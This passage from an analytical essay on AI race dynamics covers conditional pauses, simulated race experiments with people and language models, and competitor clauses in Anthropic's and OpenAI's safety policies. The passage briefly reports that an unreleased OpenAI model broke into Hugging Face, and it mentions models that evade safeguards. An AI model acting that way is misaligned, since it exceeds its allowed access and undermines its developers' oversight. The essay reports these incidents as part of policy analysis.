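The lead also has to be long enough. A leader that stops while its rival races on has only until the rival catches up. In the debt example, a one-month lead would repay the safety debt from one month of racing if g is 0.5, but only from about a week of racing if g is 0.2. Plan C counts on safety moving much faster once everyone in the company works on it, and this could well happen for faults that a test can measure. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment needed about 60 hours to improve an early model, so at that speed a month would allow a dozen such attempts.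 The same speedup may not apply to judging whether a superintelligent system is safe to release.

Estimates of how long the lead would be vary widely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, put the plan's expected lead at 6 to 12 months in an exchange with Alexander that Mowshowitz reproduces. Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90 per cent chance of working, explaining that he puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and expects a much better plan to cut it by a little more than half. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect a solution to alignment within that lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic and expects the company to have less than a month of lead to use.

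Buterin objects to the plan on principle. He thinks it is equivalent to a crude nationalist call to win the race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first. Every competitor can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, they create the race each of them wanted to avoid. Against Alexander, Buterin cites one of Alexander's own older essays, in which he recommended "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and warned against violence, which works equally well for everyone. Racing is like violence in this respect, because speed helps a careless company as much as a careful one.

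Plan C might still work for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but announcing it would give those rivals a strong reason to speed up.

### A pause that can end

The objection that pausing leaves the race to careless companies applies to a company that stops for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (3 November 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking this weak version and admitting it only deep into his essay. Irving defends a conditional or limited pause, in which a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. If this doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training. Meanwhile, it moves its capability staff to alignment and product work so it doesn't have to fire them.

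Alexander had complained about this kind of misreading a few months earlier, in his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026). In it, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying as though the United States would pause alone.

Irving's pause is close to the trial slowdown above. It assumes that rivals might respond, though nobody has to be sure they will, and that a company can spare part of its lead to find out. If nobody follows, the time isn't wasted, because the staff have spent it on safety work and on products that earn money. The slowdown model also suggests giving up once the rival has drawn level and is still racing, because a company that waits beyond that point no longer determines how dangerous the frontier is.

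Irving also disputes that a conditional pause is easier to get than a plain one. A company can carry out a plain pause by giving orders to its own teams, and can define it in terms of how it already organises its work. It can adapt that definition to fit better with what other companies do. If the pause depends on others, the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. The same problem applies to his own proposal, since somebody has to decide that the others haven't followed. It is also a serious problem for the grim trigger, which game theorists usually describe as if each player saw the other's move directly.

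A rival trying to predict whether Google DeepMind would follow a pause would find ambiguous evidence. In *Special Report*, Shapira plays a January 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, considers whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," he answers, adding that the coordination would be hard. In July Sébastien Krier, who works on frontier policy at the same company, replied to someone's support for a coordinated slowdown with a mocking meme of a figure pointing a rifle at someone in a Pause AI hat.

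Protesters had tried to turn such remarks into commitments. *Open Thread 424*, a post on Alexander's blog, reports that a group called StopTheRace planned to demonstrate outside AI companies' offices on 21 March 2026 and ask each company to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world did. The group left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy did not include an explicit commitment. Alexander called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

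A company risks almost nothing by promising to stop if everyone else stops, because one rival's refusal releases it from the promise. The promise is still useful, because if a company won't make it, rivals can infer that they are probably in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that pauses now and resumes if nobody joins risks some of its lead, so rivals have better reason to believe it is willing to stop.

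### Persuading governments instead of rivals

Mowshowitz published his reply the day before Irving's. He agrees with Alexander that Plan A is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the world as a whole should support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, though he doesn't find this obvious for any single person or group. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though extreme ones could damage it. He denies that people who worry about AI have reached a consensus in favour of SURA, and says few of them hold the full version.

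Mowshowitz's mechanism is different from anything in the models. He thinks that people who quit major laboratories while raising the alarm obviously help make others aware of the danger and bring a global pause closer. If governments imposed such a pause, a rival's private incentives would matter much less. He still sees some value in a lead, because Plan C relies on one and he accepts that many good outcomes would come from Plan C. He is unsure how hard alignment is and how one more resignation or pause would affect Plan C. Alexander sees a resource thrown away, but Mowshowitz wants to "talk price", meaning how much time a slowdown gains and how much that time is worth.

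Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose a global pause would cut Alexander's 25 per cent risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent. If a pause by one developer that no rival joined raised the risk to 27 per cent, the pause would be worth trying if it had more than about a 9 per cent chance of leading to a global one. If a failed pause raised the risk to 35 per cent, that chance would have to be above 33 per cent.

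In Alexander's scenario, the companies stop for good, so he expects a failed pause to do a lot of harm. In Irving's, they start again after a while, which should make failure much less harmful. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what sort of pause people are asking for. The chance of success is harder to settle because there are hardly any past cases to judge from.

Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that a company may build something dangerous because somebody else would build it anyway. His objection is moral, so it doesn't depend on what rivals would do. He accepts that weighing the benefits against the harms might still justify going ahead, but says people shouldn't then pretend that it isn't wrong.

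### Does influence require being in front?

Anthropic has another reason not to fall behind. Sarah Heck, who works for the company, has claimed that it can't do safety from second place. If she is right, a slowdown would deprive the world of a careful company's influence, even if its rivals became no more dangerous.

How plausible this is depends on what the company needs the lead for. Research is a weak example, because a company a few weeks behind still has models nearly as capable as the leader's, and the agents that beat human researchers at fixing known faults did so on small open models that anybody can download. A laboratory several years behind couldn't study dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. That is a reason to stay in the race, but a developer can do so without being in first place.

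Influence over other companies doesn't obviously depend on being in first place either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains the company's "Race to the Top" in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026). He writes that it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

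One company's restraint can spread this way without any threat. The company must appeal to recruits and customers, but according to Mowshowitz, Amodei admits that it can spread its restraint from second place or a tie for first. Mowshowitz adds that a company that also races for the lead encourages its rivals to race too. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The evidence that the mechanism works is Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in believing it.

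The best argument for Heck's claim is about influencing governments. CA23, who is mostly critical of Anthropic, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Politicians are more likely to listen to a company that builds the systems they are worried about. It is much less clear that they would stop listening if a rival's model were slightly better. If CA23 is right that leads now last less than a month, a company whose influence depended on having the best model could lose and regain that influence several times a year.

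In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the leader can slow the frontier by slowing down, which gives its rival a chance to catch up and join the slowdown. A company in second place that slows down only falls further behind. This gives a careful company a reason to want the lead, but only if it is willing to give it up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

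## Experiments with people and language models in a simulated race

In most of the models so far, developers work out which option benefits them most and choose it. Real people might panic, copy each other or misjudge the odds. To see how people behave, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had them race against each other for money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Han had earlier helped simulate the same kind of race on a computer in *To regulate or not*.

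They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant played a company racing against one other person, under these rules:

- In each round, both players choose at the same time. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
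- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20 per cent chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the players are level, they split the prize.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who was always unsafe faces the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. One who was unsafe half the time faces half of that.
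- The loser can't suffer a setback.

After each round, players saw what the other had chosen, along with both players' positions, earnings and accumulated risk.

### What the payoffs reward

Players also earned points in every round. Each got 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe, while a player who was safe alone got 0.6 and one who was unsafe alone got 2.4. Each round is therefore a deadlock, in which being unsafe earns more whatever the other player does and both do better unsafe than safe, so any dilemma has to come from the race as a whole. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe finish with 59 points each, including half the prize. Two who are always unsafe finish with 68 each, but keep them only if no setback follows. Their average is 68 × (1 − maximum risk), which falls below 59 when the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent.

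The same arithmetic gives the average total for each combination of players who never change their choice:

| Player and rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

For such players, the race is a deadlock at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and a coordination game at 60 and 90 per cent. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three groups played in that range.

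Always choosing safety is a poor strategy because real players can change their minds. A player who is unsafe once and safe from then on beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so this player averages about 99 points instead of 59.

Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last choice, one opening safely and the other unsafely. At 10 and 60 per cent, in equilibrium both players are unsafe in every round. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to open safely and then copy each other, so both are safe in every round.

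Part of the reason is that, at a 90 per cent risk, losing on purpose earns more points than winning. A player who opens safely and then copies a reckless rival finishes half a step behind, but collects 16.6 points in nine rounds and keeps them all. The rival wins the prize but keeps it only one time in ten, for an average of 11.8 points.

### What people did

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices by people, from round 2 |
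|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% | 56% |

Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60. People were no safer at 90 per cent, even though a winner who had been unsafe in 56 per cent of rounds had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. That group was unsafe somewhat more often, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

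The researchers had also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how often they acted unsafely. Each participant had chosen one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Their choice of gamble didn't predict how they raced.

The rival's most recent choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafely were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, adjusting for the players' positions and the player's own earlier choices. This would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. People who chose unsafely in the first round also tended to do so more often later.

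Domingos and Han hadn't planned that analysis, and they warn that it can't establish cause and effect. Their planned analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. It found that a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3 if the player had just been safe and 1.8 if the player had just been unsafe. The lower figure just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. People probably responded to their rivals, but the larger estimate from the unplanned analysis may partly reflect differences between pairs.

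#### Falling behind

The title of the paper gives the most prominence to falling behind, for which the evidence is weaker. In the simpler version of the main analysis, a player's position has no clear effect. An effect appears only when the analysis lets it vary with what both players did in the round before. Its estimates work out as follows:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
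|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both players had been safe, players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe than players who were ahead. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again than players who were behind. Falling behind may therefore tempt a careful player to start making unsafe choices, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes people more reckless in general.

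#### A dominant strategy or a response?

People chose unsafe development 58 per cent of the time, and more often when their rival had just chosen it. If they had treated it as a dominant strategy, they would have chosen it in nearly every round, whatever their rival had done. The results therefore suggest that they were responding to their rivals instead. There is weaker evidence that they were responding to falling behind.

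This fits the idea that developers race because they see others racing. But it doesn't show that people would respond the same way in a true prisoner's dilemma. In the 60 and 90 per cent groups, the race as a whole resembled a coordination game, in which it makes sense to do what one's rival does. A clear response in the 10 per cent group would be stronger evidence, because two reckless players there earned more than two careful ones. But the analysis pools all three groups.

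Much of what people did also remains unexplained. Domingos and Han fitted a model in which players tend to copy whoever earns more, and it matched the data best when earnings had little effect on copying. With the fitted values, a player who compares strategies with someone earning 50 points more would switch to that person's strategy 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if earnings made no difference.

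### From players to companies

An experiment like this can show that seeing a rival cut corners is enough to make some people do the same, even when the rival is a stranger and the prize is £2, but not how often a company would do so. The participants decided alone, within two minutes, and had none of their own money at stake. A company has much more to gain and lose. It also has safety staff who may object to cutting corners, investors who may press for it, and a reputation that lasts beyond one race.

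The experiment differs most from the argument for releasing early in whom a setback harms. That argument depends on a catastrophe harming everybody, including the developer that waited. In the experiment, a player who was always safe faced no risk, however reckless the rival was. Selfish players therefore had more reason to be careful than they would if the harm were shared, yet many were unsafe anyway. But nobody outside the race could get hurt, so a player with a conscience had little reason to hold back. A real danger to the public might make some people more careful, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

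Other features of the experiment probably made the race fiercer than competition between AI companies. The runner-up got no share of the prize, whereas a company that comes second can still sell its product. Players also saw each other's choices immediately, while companies often learn what safety work a rival has skipped only months later, if at all. Companies would therefore respond less strongly to what rivals actually do, and might respond more to rumours.

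### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Five of the seven were small, cheap versions. Pham and colleagues then measured how well five facts about the race predicted each player's next choice. The last column shows the share of the predictive weight given to the rival's previous choice.

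| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 | Weight of the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely about as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with its rival's last choice. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more careful than people, but the rival's last choice predicted the model's behaviour about as well as it predicted people's. A model that matches people's average rate of unsafe choices therefore isn't necessarily a good stand-in for them.

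The 43 per cent for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model was unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was low and on almost none when it was high. Both copies did the same, so the rival's last choice indicated little beyond the risk level. This is close to the best joint policy for two identical players, since two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones when the maximum risk is 10 per cent and much worse when it is 90. The pattern doesn't prove that the model had worked this out.

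People also differed from each other far more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in how players acted over the first five rounds, which together covered about 87 per cent of the players. All eleven occurred among the people, while 95 per cent of the players run by GPT-5-nano fell into three. An average over many runs of one model is therefore weak evidence of how an industry of differing companies would behave.

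In some runs, Pham and colleagues also gave the models a sentence describing the company executive's attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Willingness to gamble had made no difference among people, but they had brought their own attitudes to the game instead of being told how to behave.

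It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story. The larger models may well do better, but without the same test nobody can tell whether a safe choice reflects strategy, caution or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

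#### More than two companies

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in races of three, four and five companies.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

The races did not become steadily more dangerous with more companies, although theory generally predicts that they should. But Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. If everybody always makes the same choice, safety gives the higher payoff only when the maximum risk is above 13 per cent with two companies, and above 20, 26 and 33 per cent with three, four and five. The results therefore can't separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of a weaker reward for safety.

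Both models were unsafe more often in last place than in the lead (33 versus 20 per cent for GPT-5-nano, and 87 versus 84 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano). This pattern resembles fear of falling behind. When the instructions described a bold executive, however, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because unsafe choices move a company forward, so the companies in the lead tend to be those that had already made more unsafe choices. The same problem makes it hard to isolate the effect of position on people's choices.

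### A prisoner's dilemma with and without a story

None of the human groups played a race whose total payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, but language models have been tested on that game. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 490 prisoner's dilemmas set in realistic, high-stakes situations. The models recommended what one of the parties should do, rather than acting for themselves. Each dilemma lasted a single round, so no party could reward or punish a rival later.

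When copies of the same model advised both sides, both copies recommended cooperation in 47 per cent of cases on average. Many of the models reliably defected, so others must have cooperated much more often than the average. The incentives were the same for every model, so they can't explain that difference.

Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs, and the models chose the equilibrium, in which both sides defect, about 91 per cent of the time. With the stories, many models' choices had evidently reflected things that the payoffs left out, such as harm to other people. A developer that asked a model whether to release early could therefore get different advice depending on whether it described the people at risk or gave only a table of its own gains and losses.

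## What developers' safety policies say about rivals

AI developers have put part of their response to rivals in writing, whereas people in the race experiment decided theirs one round at a time. The developers' safety policies list dangerous capabilities that a model might acquire and the safeguards the company will have in place when it does. Some of these commitments hold whatever rivals do, but others, called competitor clauses, let a company change its safeguards because of what a rival does. A lowering clause lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them, while a matching clause promises more restraint if rivals also show restraint.

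If a company means what it writes, each commitment reveals something about how it ranks the four payoffs:

| Commitment | Preference it implies |
|---|---|
| To keep a safeguard whatever rivals do | Holding back alone over racing alongside a rival (S over P) |
| To keep a safeguard unless a rival drops it | Racing alongside a rival over holding back alone (P over S) |
| To wait if rivals wait | Mutual restraint over racing alone (R over T) |

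A developer in a stag hunt could sincerely write both a lowering clause and a matching clause. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a developer could sincerely write only the lowering clause, though it might add a matching clause to look cooperative. A promise to keep a safeguard whatever happens may also mean only that the safeguard puts little burden on the developer.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

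Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each required, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The policy allowed an exception in response to rivals only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, gave the company more freedom over how to test its models but kept the commitment not to train or deploy them without adequate safeguards.

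Version 3.0 ended that pledge on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and seems still to have been in force in December. In it, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

For some dangers, Anthropic's own commitments nearly match what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections or improve on them. These include filters that block dangerous requests, along with repeated testing to see whether the filters can be broken. The company expects these protections to meet its recommendation for the industry.

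The lists differ more for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic promises to protect against more of the likely threats, at least as strongly as it does now. But it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale, and it doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

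The difference between the lists is work that Anthropic believes such a model would require but hasn't promised to do unilaterally. If the company used the model without doing that work, it would be in safety debt by its own standard. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing in advance how much of this debt it is prepared to take on.

The company's main reason for the change was the collective action problem. Semafor reported that a board member gave another reason, writing that the new system allows flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them and had his sailors tie him up beforehand so that he couldn't.

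Developers have good reason to stay flexible about which safeguards they use, because nobody can specify years in advance what a future model will need. But a company can revise its list of safeguards and still promise to pause if they prove inadequate, so Anthropic's case for dropping that promise has to depend on what its rivals might do.

Many of Anthropic's remaining unconditional promises concern disclosure. It must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, show unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and protect staff who report violations of the policy. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its procedures. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

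Anthropic can change even its unconditional commitments. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a revision, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. The original pledge to pause lasted 29 months, and Anthropic then issued five versions of its new policy in under five months. Most of the later revisions were small, and some tightened oversight. Still, a rival deciding whether to rely on one of these commitments has to consider how long it will last.

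### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of 15 April 2025, contains a lowering clause. OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model with a High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. But if another company develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower what it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet these conditions:

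- The change must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's, and it must share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This is the marginal-risk argument, which depends on how the harms from separate releases combine. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

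Fortune (2025) reports that several safety and security experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and its attention to emerging threats, such as models that evade safeguards, while others were concerned. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

The clause is narrow if read literally. If each careless release brings its own chance of disaster, a second one nearly always adds to the overall risk, so OpenAI could seldom meet the first condition. It could do so when a rival's release has already done almost all the harm, for instance by making the same weapon instructions available to everyone. OpenAI also has to confirm that a rival has actually built or released such a system, whereas the argument for releasing early starts from the belief that rivals will release whatever happens.

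But OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. The framework doesn't specify whether a higher baseline should make the group stricter or more lenient, and it doesn't apply the lowering clause's conditions to this judgement. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without invoking the clause. Outsiders would find out only if OpenAI mentioned this in the reasoning it promises to publish for major releases.

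#### The version in force

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite involving outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. In July it had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

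In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its existing framework. It gave another model the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new framework by early December, so the April 2025 clause on lowering its requirements was apparently still in force.

However, the company's practice had moved ahead of that text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new requirements for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Developers also have legal duties that a clause in a voluntary policy can't remove. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European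 Union's code of practice. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI once went much further than promising to match a careful rival. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

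The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why such a promise could be valuable. When the leader is ahead by 0.2, cutting the rival's enmity from 0.8 to 0.2 would let the leader move from a quarter of full safety to full safety. A company that would rather help a careful leader than beat it behaves like a rival with very low enmity, which gives the leader time to finish its safety work.

But the leader has to believe the promise, and the Charter let OpenAI decide whether a project was value-aligned and safety-conscious. A company that considers itself the safest may never find a rival that qualifies. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since advocating safety would not be enough. And if several companies were close to AGI, helping one of them wouldn't stop the others from racing.

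OpenAI once cited its Charter's promise as evidence of its good incentives, alongside the cap on its shareholders' returns, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. But Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious competitor. That month Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people "do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Sharing can weaken a race by making second place more valuable, but it doesn't give a careful leader the extra time that the promise was meant to provide.

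Anthropic's current policy contains three narrower promises, in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
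| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay while in the lead resembles the trial slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the leader uses its lead for safety work and may resume racing once its rival catches up. The promise to match careful competitors is what one would expect from a player in a stag hunt.

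Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely case. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic could still choose to pause in such a race, but rivals can't plan around that possibility as they could around a promise. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and the policy adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic used this freedom in the autumn, when it delayed training its next model.

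The promises to delay also take effect late. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that is making AI progress about twice as fast as before. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes. By the time a company has a highly capable model, a race to AGI may have few rounds left, and the fear of future punishment will do little to keep anyone careful.

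Critics doubt that matching clauses constrain the companies. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an issue of the technology newsletter Tech Trenches, mocks an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to the promise to match competitors if all of them are careful. Anthropic has a partial answer, since the promise counts companies as competitors only if they have a highly capable model or soon will. A careless company close behind would still release Anthropic from the promise, but not one several years behind.

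Matching competitors also raises a company's safeguards only to the competitors' level. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the standard Anthropic regards as the highest "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every company could keep its promise to match the others and still leave the public in danger.

### When each policy depends on the others

Suppose two developers both have a lowering clause, and high safeguards correspond to being careful in the running example. A harm of 30 makes this a coordination game, in which it is stable for both companies to have high safeguards and also stable for both to have low ones. The clauses then describe what the developers would want to do anyway.

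With a harm of 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a lowering clause can help. A company that may lower its safeguards only after its rival does has also promised not to lower them first. If both companies keep that promise, each gets 60 instead of 48.

An unconditional pledge wouldn't have this effect, because a rival can get 68 by accelerating while the company stays careful no matter what. If the company will respond in kind, the rival gets 68 only until the response and 48 afterward, so it does better to stay at 60 if the response is quick. This is the best argument for a policy that depends on rivals. If the companies really are in a prisoner's dilemma, it also supports Anthropic's decision to abandon its old, almost unconditional pledge.

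In the coordination game, the unconditional pledge is better. If one company is careful, its rival gets 60 by being careful too and 50 by accelerating, so the rival races only if it fears that the other company will race. An unconditional pledge removes that fear. A lowering clause leaves some of it, because the company might misread the evidence and use the clause by mistake. A company that wants to justify a competitor clause therefore has to say which game it thinks it is in.

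These comparisons include only the companies' payoffs. If the harms from each company add up, a company that keeps its safeguards while a rival is careless still protects the public, even if it doesn't influence anyone.

#### One careless newcomer

More competitors make high safeguards harder to sustain. In the coordination game with a harm of 30, a developer needs to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be careful. If it has several rivals, and one careless rival is enough to leave it with the lower payoffs, it needs to be that confident that all of them will be careful. If each is independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, the chance that all of them are is 73 per cent with three rivals but only 66 per cent with four, which is just below the threshold. A fourth rival could therefore start a race even if every company was willing to wait.

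OpenAI's requirement for proof guards against this, because doubts about a rival don't trigger the clause. An actual release by a careless newcomer could, and it may affect several companies at once. Suppose the release brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four established companies respond by lowering their safeguards, and each adds an independent 2 per cent chance. Each can claim to have added less than two percentage points, which it may not consider a meaningful increase, but together they have raised the chance from 10 to 17 per cent. To prevent this, the companies would have to apply OpenAI's first condition to their combined effect.

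Safeguards that are weakened in response to a rival may also stay weak. OpenAI's clause contains no rule for restoring them once the rival has improved, so each company could wait for the others to go first. Anthropic's promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards could help reverse the decline, but it covers only measures that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor.

#### Staying above the rival

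OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the other company should stop a downward spiral. If both companies had to meet this condition, they couldn't keep lowering their safeguards below each other's, because at most one can be more protective than the other at any time.

In practice, each company measures its own safeguards. Suppose every company overrates itself by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and one lowers its safeguards to 60. Its rival then drops to what it believes is just above 60 but is really just above 50. The first company responds by dropping to what it believes is just above 50 but is really just above 40. At every step, both could sincerely claim to be the safer of the two.

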